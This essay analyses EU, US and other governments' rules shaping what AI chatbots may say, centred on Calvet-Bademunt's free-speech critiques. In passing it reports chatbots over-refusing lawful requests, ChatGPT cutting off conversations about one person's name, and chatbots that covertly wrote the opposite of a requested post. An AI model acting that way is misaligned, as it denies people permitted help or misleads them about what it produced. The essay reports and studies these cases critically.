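The formal record looks less alarming. Calvet-Bademunt followed it in a series of summaries for Tech Policy Press, a website about technology and democracy. In the earliest, *Digital Services Act Roundup*, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata (2024) counted 24 requests for information to platforms. Seventeen dealt with researchers' access to data, eight mentioned the protection of minors and six mentioned illegal content, with some covering more than one subject. Several also referred to what the authors call "lawful but awful" content.

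The next summary, for February and March 2024, recorded new proceedings against TikTok and AliExpress, as well as requests about generative AI. In the June and July summary, Calvet-Bademunt reported that LinkedIn had switched off a tool for targeting advertisements by users' LinkedIn groups after receiving only a request for information. The tool concerned advertising rather than opinions, but LinkedIn's decision supports his view that companies change their services long before anyone fines them.

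A DSA case normally moves from requests for information to an investigation, preliminary findings and a final decision, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) explains. Calvet-Bademunt examined the case against X more closely than any other. In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation that covered X's duty to reduce systemic risks, including illegal content and "information manipulation". The preliminary findings of July 2024 were much narrower. The Commission objected to blue check marks that misled users about who was verified, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers seeking data.

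Calvet-Bademunt (2024), in *DSA Showdown*, criticised two accounts of these findings. Some media had reported that the Commission was charging X with letting disinformation spread, although the findings did not deal with disinformation. Musk claimed that the Commission had offered X an "illegal secret deal" to censor quietly. The offer was apparently the DSA's ordinary settlement procedure, which requires the Commission to publish its settlement decisions. Calvet-Bademunt still warned that a company could use the procedure to promise more than the law requires.

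On 5 December 2025, two years after opening its case, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. The decision rested on the same three grounds, as Năsulea (2025) reported in *Europe's First DSA Fine Against X*. The Commission punished X for misleading design and a lack of transparency, not for anything its users had said. In January 2026 the Commission opened a further investigation of X, partly over Grok's sexualised images.

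The Commission has not used the systemic-risk duties mainly against opinions. In July 2026 it used them in preliminary findings against Meta over the "addictive design" of Instagram and Facebook, including infinite scroll and autoplay, according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). The closest it has come to political speech is an investigation into election risks on TikTok, opened in December 2024 after Romania annulled its presidential election. Calvet-Bademunt's worry therefore remains reasonable, though investigating how a platform handles manipulation does not necessarily threaten lawful opinions.

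### Would AI companies block too much?

The EU chapter of the 2025 report contains one concrete case of an AI company apparently blocking too much for legal reasons. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT made false statements about him. ChatGPT later ended conversations when his name came up, probably because OpenAI had programmed it to do so. The case shows that legal risk can lead a company to block harmless text. But blocking a name is an easy way to satisfy one complainant, and a company can't meet a general duty to assess risks so easily.

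Liability law may therefore be the more likely cause of over-blocking. The DSA protects platforms from liability for users' illegal posts if the platforms remove the posts promptly once notified. Calvet-Bademunt and his colleagues think the DSA is very unlikely to protect developers from liability for text their models generate. New EU rules, due to take effect in December 2026, treat software and AI as products and make developers strictly liable for defects that cause certain harms, including medically recognised psychological harm.

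The European Court of Human Rights, which is outside the EU but strongly influences EU law, has also become more willing to accept limits on online speech. It let Estonia hold a news site responsible for readers' defamatory comments, and let France convict a politician for being slow to remove other people's unlawful comments from his Facebook page. If judges treated AI developers the same way, a single bad answer could lead to a lawsuit. That risk seems to give developers a stronger reason to block content than a yearly risk review does.

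The think tank's own prompt tests show no sign that the AI Act has made chatbots stricter. Refusals fell between the two studies, while the EU was adopting the law and companies were preparing for it, and the French company Mistral had one of the most permissive models. This is weak evidence against Calvet-Bademunt's prediction, because the Commission could not yet fine AI developers and the companies had other reasons to loosen their chatbots. Repeating the tests now would be more informative, especially if the team compared answers given inside and outside the EU.

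### What the Code of Practice changed

The AI Act leaves many details to a Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to convince the Commission that it complies in some other way. Calvet-Bademunt reasonably concluded that few companies would depart from the Code just to protect unpopular speech.

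He made his requests in November 2024, while more than 1,000 people were taking part in the drafting:

- The drafters should consider freedom of expression when they identify risks.
- Restrictions built into a model should go no further than necessary.
- Companies should prefer counterarguments, fact-checks and advance warnings to censorship when they deal with misinformation and hate speech.
- Journalists and researchers should be able to use the models to study controversial subjects.

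The first draft, published later that month, listed large-scale discrimination and large-scale manipulation, including disinformation, among the systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights had moved to a list that companies could choose to consider.

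Laura Lazaro Cabrera, Laura Caroli and David Evan Harris argued that risks to fundamental rights must not become optional, although the shorter list may seem like good news to someone worried about speech. The AI Act's text supports them. It names fundamental rights alongside safety and public security, and a code that explains how to comply with a law should not remove part of it. A company under commercial pressure is also unlikely to spend much on tests it can skip.

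Their argument creates a problem for Calvet-Bademunt, because freedom of expression is one of the rights that would have become optional. If companies must assess the risk that a model suppresses lawful speech, it is hard to explain why they may ignore the risk that it discriminates. He could answer that the Code should require companies to assess both risks but define them narrowly. That would be better than leaving both out, although it would give the Commission more to enforce.

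The final Code, published in July 2025, is a compromise. It keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to look for others in five broad areas taken from the AI Act, including fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include risks to freedom of expression, as well as hateful, radicalising and false content. More than 20 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, signed at least part of it, but Meta refused.

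Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues wrote that the Code "does little to alleviate these concerns". This is too harsh. In one passage, they describe hateful and radicalising content as risks that companies should address and mitigate. In another, they say companies "should consider mitigating" the risks of false and radicalising content, which is closer to what the Code requires. A signatory has to consider whether such content is a systemic risk, but it can conclude that it isn't. The Code also explicitly mentions free expression, which Calvet-Bademunt had found lacking in the AI Act's definition.

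His other requests were less successful. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering user inputs and model outputs, and training a model to refuse some requests. It does not instruct companies to try counterarguments first. Harmful manipulation also remained on the list of risks that companies must assess. This entry is the most likely to affect lawful speech, since political speech is largely an attempt to change what people believe and do. The Code focuses on large-scale deception and influence, but each company still has to decide what counts as ordinary persuasion.

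### Enforcement and the alternative to EU rules

The Commission has been able to enforce these AI Act duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, impose fines and order a model off the market. It calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. By early December 2026, no publicly known action under these powers had concerned lawful speech.

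The law also limits what the Commission can do. Under Article 101, the Commission has to hear a developer before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards protect companies more than users. If a company quietly makes its chatbot more cautious after technical talks with the Commission, there is no fine to challenge, and users may never learn why the answers changed.

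Supporters of the DSA reply that regulators also worry about excessive blocking. In 2025 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators and the Commission, published its first report on systemic risks. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes the report's warning that over-moderation may harm civic discourse and freedom of expression, and describes this emphasis as partly a tactical answer to accusations of censorship. The board cited work by The Future of Free Speech. In theory, a regulator that took the warning seriously could act against a platform for removing too much content.

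Martin Husovec, a legal scholar who specialises in the DSA, has a stronger reply. He argues that without the DSA, member states might pass harsher laws of their own. Germany passed such a law in 2017, giving large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts after a complaint, and the DSA has largely replaced it. France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during riots in May 2024. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata cite this as proof that Europe can abuse concerns about public security, but a national government imposed the block, not the Commission.

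Husovec shows that repealing the DSA could make things worse, but this does not justify vague wording. The DSA also has not removed every harsh national law. In 2025, Croatia, the Czech Republic and Hungary, for example, still had criminal laws against deliberately spreading disinformation that threatens peace or public order. Calvet-Bademunt's position is closer to Husovec's than it sounds. In his 2024 articles, he asks for careful enforcement and a better Code, not repeal, and the 2025 report ranks the EU second of six jurisdictions for protecting free speech in generative AI.

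The EU has since written a narrower rule for AI content. The July 2026 amendment bans AI systems meant to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The recitals explain which images fall outside the ban, such as cartoonish depictions, and why the EU considers this limit on free expression proportionate. A developer can tell from that text what it has to prevent, which is much harder with "negative effects" on "the society as a whole".

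## Election deepfakes, politically neutral AI and the ranking of national laws

A narrow rule is harder to write for election fakes than for intimate images, because a fabricated video of a politician can be a fraud, a joke or an ordinary campaign advertisement. In *The AI Election Panic*, Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argued that AI-made content had little effect on recent elections and that governments should therefore not ban political deepfakes outright. He and his colleagues also object when officials demand "neutral" or "accurate" chatbots. The argument against bans works for most political fakes, but it is weak for a convincing one released just before a vote. The objection to officials' demands is stronger, though it doesn't adequately address plain factual errors.

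### How much fakes mattered in 2024

Many people expected the 2024 elections to go badly. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb. In a Pew poll that September, 57 percent of American adults said they were very concerned about AI-driven election misinformation.

Calvet-Bademunt cites two studies to argue that these fears were overblown. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in the British, French, European or American elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined all 78 cases in a database of election-related AI use compiled by the magazine WIRED. Half of the content was not deceptive, and the deceptive half mostly reached people who were already inclined to believe it. He adds that Photoshop and ordinary video editing remained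 cheap and about as effective as AI. Regulation explains little of AI's limited effect, since the AI Act did not yet apply and many US states had no relevant law.

This is good evidence against rushing to pass a law to stop a wave of fakes, but weaker evidence that a single fake can't do damage. One fake could move a few thousand votes without researchers detecting it, especially since, as he acknowledges, they had little access to data. He also accepts that the findings may not hold for local elections and may need updating as the technology improves.

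### What the state laws banned

By September 2024, nineteen US states had laws on AI in political campaigns. By March 2025, three of them (California, Minnesota and Texas) had banned making or sharing election deepfakes in certain circumstances.

Calvet-Bademunt objects mainly to the wording of these bans. Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake before an election with the intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result, aims shared by nearly every negative campaign advertisement. Many of the laws also lack exceptions for satire. California's governor signed a ban after a parody video imitated Kamala Harris's voice, so the state appeared to be legislating against parody.

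American courts have mostly given him reason for confidence. A federal judge blocked the California law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down the next year. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) quote the judge's ruling that the state "cannot pre-emptively sterilize political content". They reported in December 2025 that experts expected Minnesota's law to fail too. Legislators still pursued such laws in 2026, when FIRE counted election deepfakes as a central focus of state AI bills and objected that the bills often restrict core political speech.

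Calvet-Bademunt wants governments to use existing defamation and fraud laws, support fact-checking, teach media literacy, and give researchers better data instead of imposing bans. He is lukewarm about compulsory labels and watermarks. They restrict speech less than bans do, but malicious users can evade them, and in the United States they may still violate the First Amendment. FIRE objects to them more strongly, arguing that they compel speech.

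### A fake on the eve of a vote

Suppose someone posts a realistic video of a candidate admitting to taking bribes on the evening before a close election. Calvet-Bademunt's remedies would do little before the polls close. The forger won't add a label, a defamation suit takes months, and media literacy takes years to build. Fact-checkers might expose the video overnight, but some people would vote without seeing the correction.

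The closest case in Calvet-Bademunt's article is from Slovakia, where a fake audio clip released shortly before the 2023 parliamentary election appeared to capture opposition leader Michal Šimečka discussing electoral fraud. He argues that the clip was quickly debunked and that distrust of institutions, pro-Russian sentiment and politicians' own falsehoods complicate any estimate of its effect. He is right, but the difficulty of estimating the effect doesn't show that it was small.

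Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Meta removed the video and she won easily, but her lead was so large that her victory is weak evidence of how the same video would affect a close contest.

Existing law can at least punish the person behind a deepfake after it has spread. In January 2024, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million, but in 2025 a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

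A criminal ban on deepfakes would have the same problem with timing, and an anonymous or foreign forger would ignore it. Only a fast court order or a duty on platforms to remove the video could help before the polls open. Both are risky, because a politician caught on a genuine recording would call it fake and use the same procedure against it.

A defensible law would therefore have to be very narrow. It could cover realistic depictions of things a candidate never said or did, published in the last days of a campaign by someone who knows they are false, with an exception for satire and a quick ruling by a judge. Such a law could plausibly pass the Article 19 test, since it would protect voters' rights and leave most political fakes legal. It would be less likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, because the First Amendment has no general exception for false speech. Calvet-Bademunt asks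 for state bans to be "repealed or revised", which leaves room for such a law, but he doesn't say what revision he would accept.

### "Woke AI" and the White House

Deepfake laws restrict what people do with AI, but governments have also started to complain about the political content of chatbots' answers. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the models federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order cited, among other justifications, an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the American founders. The complaint about slant had some basis, since the think tank's own 2024 test found a leftward tilt.

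Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama consider the order's operative sections "largely reasonable", although its opening describes diversity programmes as a "destructive" ideology. The order applies only to what the government buys, and a government may decide what it wants from a supplier, much as any other customer can. A company can comply largely by disclosing specifications and evaluations.

They worry more about pressure on what companies offer everyone else. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on several political topics. When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats against Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had led to the changes, he answered, "Probably." Trump was only guessing at Meta's motives, and the changes allowed more speech. Still, a company that changes its rules to please one president may restrict speech if a later president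 wants it to.

### The Dutch warning

In October 2025, shortly before a national election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned that chatbots, including those of OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, were "unreliable and clearly biased" when they gave voting advice. The regulator had given chatbots profiles of imaginary voters whose views matched particular parties. In more than half the cases, the chatbots recommended either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Some other parties almost never came first, even when a profile fitted them exactly. The regulator suggested that the advice might breach the AI Act and sent its findings to the European Commission.

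In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) argue that demanding politically neutral chatbots is a mistake being made on both sides of the Atlantic. Europeans read partisan newspapers that tell them how to vote, so they argue that chatbots should not have to meet a stricter standard. They also question how anyone could measure neutrality impartially. They propose instead a market with many different models, including open-source ones that developers can adapt, so that no single company or authority controls the political answers.

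The comparison with newspapers does not fit this case well, because a partisan newspaper tells readers which party it prefers, while these chatbots were supposed to tell voters which party matched their own views. They often got it wrong, which is closer to a factual error than to an editorial opinion. Anyone can check for this error without a theory of neutrality by giving a chatbot a profile built from one party's positions and seeing whether it recommends that party. More competition would not necessarily solve the problem, because chatbots from several companies favoured the same two parties.

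Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt's argument about the remedy is stronger. The regulator wanted companies to prevent their chatbots from being used for voting advice at all. Under the Article 19 test, companies should first try a milder measure, such as a warning about the error rate or a link to one of the specialised Dutch voting-advice websites.

### The FTC and "suppression of accuracy"

The American campaign moved beyond government purchasing in 2026. In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain how its powers apply when developers alter a model's output to satisfy state law. On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, Inside Privacy reported in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

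The FTC reasons that AI companies have for years marketed their products as giving the best and most reliable answers they can. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the agency concludes that a company can deceive its customers, in breach of Section 5 of the FTC Act, if it steers a model away from the right answer without disclosing this.

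The Future of Free Speech opposed the proposal in comments filed on 30 July. In the summary, *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), Kazaryan objects mainly that liability would depend on whether an answer reflects "ideological objectives", a term the FTC does not define, and that the agency singles out particular political viewpoints for suspicion. The FTC would have to decide which answers to contested questions are true and which are ideological. In its press release, The Future of Free Speech (2026) warned that this would make the government the "arbiter of truth".

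Other civil-liberties groups at least partly agreed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shared the FTC's concern that state laws against AI discrimination could suppress lawful answers, but questioned the agency's authority and the scope of its plan. The digital-rights group EFF, together with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

The FTC has a point about undisclosed steering. The think tank's own 2025 report criticised chatbots that, without telling the user, wrote the opposite of the post requested. Ordinary false advertising law could deal with a company that deliberately gave a chatbot a political slant and then advertised it as having none. The proposal is much harder to defend once the agency has to judge the ideology behind an answer.

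The comments also argue that AI developers have the same editorial rights that the think tank had already claimed for social media platforms. Kazaryan writes that developers exercise these rights when they choose training material, shape a model's behaviour and set policies for its output. She cites a 1974 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply. On that view, a chatbot's refusal to write a lawful post is an exercise of its developer's free speech, so the state can't force the developer to change it, though users can criticise it.

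### Wrong facts and slanted answers

Voters now ask chatbots about politics often enough for errors to matter. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) cites a survey finding that about one in five American voters had done so before the 2026 midterms. The day before those elections, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

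A government has very different grounds for acting on chatbots' factual errors about voting and on their recommendations of candidates. A polling date is either right or wrong, and a voter who gets the wrong one may lose the chance to vote. A rule requiring chatbots to take reasonable care over such facts would serve the rights of others, a legitimate aim under Article 19. A recommendation to vote for a particular candidate, even an unwise one, is a political opinion, and a government that polices it has an obvious interest in the outcome. Calvet-Bademunt's objection to official neutrality would be more persuasive if he explicitly accepted a rule on factual accuracy about voting.

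Slant is also hard to measure. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's CITP had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Most audits ignore such personalisation, so they may miss differences between what two voters see. The researchers used AI models from Anthropic and from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to rate each answer's partisan slant on a seven-point scale. Using a company's model to judge its own chatbot may be adequate for research, especially with a second model as a check, but it would be a weak basis for a fine.

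### How the 2025 ranking compares governments

The October 2025 report ranked six jurisdictions by how well their laws and policies protect expression in generative AI. The comparison covered AI legislation as well as rules on copyright, defamation, disinformation, hate speech and explicit content. These were the results, with the main reasons that Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama and The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) give:

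| Place | Jurisdiction | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | The First Amendment, though state laws on deepfakes could narrow its lead |
| 2 | European Union | A close second, but systemic-risk duties could encourage companies to block lawful content |
| 3 | Brazil | Strong constitutional protection, but increasingly interventionist courts and a vague AI bill |
| 4 | South Korea | Strict defamation rules and a ban on campaign deepfakes before election day |
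| 5 | India | Wide discretion for officials to decide what is harmful |
| 6 | China | Models must follow "core socialist values" |

The EU ranks second even though Calvet-Bademunt criticizes its laws, probably because the ranking covers a whole body of law and the systemic-risk duties he criticizes are only one part of it. His criticism of those duties is also mostly about how a future regulator might use them. China's rules already require chatbots to follow a particular political doctrine, whereas EU law does not.

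The American lead is less secure than the First Amendment might suggest. Colorado's AI law had not taken effect when Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama discussed it in December 2025. It exempted general chatbots from its duty of care if they had a usage policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content, but it did not define "harmful". A company could therefore gain legal protection by adopting the sort of vague policy that Calvet-Bademunt has criticised since 2024.

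The order at the top and bottom of the table seems right, but the middle deserves more caution. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi state that they drafted the American and European chapters themselves and worked with local experts on the other countries. Different experts may judge a vague law more or less harshly, which makes the gap between the EU and Brazil harder to interpret. Informal pressure, such as Trump's threats against Meta, is also easy to miss in a comparison of laws and policies.

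### Is China exporting its rules?

China's generative AI rules require developers to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that might subvert state power or disrupt economic and social order. The rules also require training data to be "true" and "objective", but the data must not lead a model to harm China's image. Ge Chen, the legal scholar who wrote the report's China chapter, concludes that developers have to exclude politically sensitive material before training starts.

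In their Lawfare article, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that China now wants other countries to adopt its approach. They cite its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which calls AI a "public good for the international community", and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organisation. They say democracies have no comparable proposal built around free expression, and they want one that protects AI-generated content as speech, rejects official demands for neutrality and clarifies vague duties to reduce risk.

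The article shows that China censors AI at home and wants influence abroad, but it does not name a government that has copied the Chinese rules, so "exporting" describes an ambition better than an established result. Chinese models offer more direct evidence of export. Anyone can download DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, so a developer in Kenya or Indonesia who builds on either may inherit some of the refusals the think tank found, without any treaty or change in local law.

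### Old laws and new chatbots

The 2026 edition of the report, published by The Future of Free Speech, again examines how governments shape expression and access to information through AI. It brings the number of countries and regions covered across the two editions from six to 12. Calvet-Bademunt summarised the main finding of both editions in The Conversation in October 2026, writing that governments often control what AI models can say through existing rules, such as laws on national security or anti-state propaganda, rather than new AI laws.

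The earlier article on the Dutch warning describes a case that fits this pattern. In July 2025, a Turkish court partially blocked Grok for producing content the court considered insulting to President Erdoğan, to modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and to religious values. Turkey did not need an AI law to do this. The finding also suggests that Calvet-Bademunt's earlier focus on the AI Act was somewhat too narrow, since a country without an AI law can still be hostile to a chatbot that criticises its leaders.

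The article gives California and Hawaii as examples of states that have banned sharing deceptive AI content about candidates around elections, although a judge had already struck down California's law. Its larger warning to American voters is that foreign governments' restrictions may change the answers Americans receive, because many technology companies apply the same policies worldwide.

In *An Export We Don't Want*, Oversight Board member Nicolas Suzor plausibly argues from the Board's refusal figures that models reflect the speech restrictions of repressive countries. But if the models picked up this caution from their training data, an American company's chatbot could sometimes refuse to mock Xi Jinping even if the company ignored every foreign censor.
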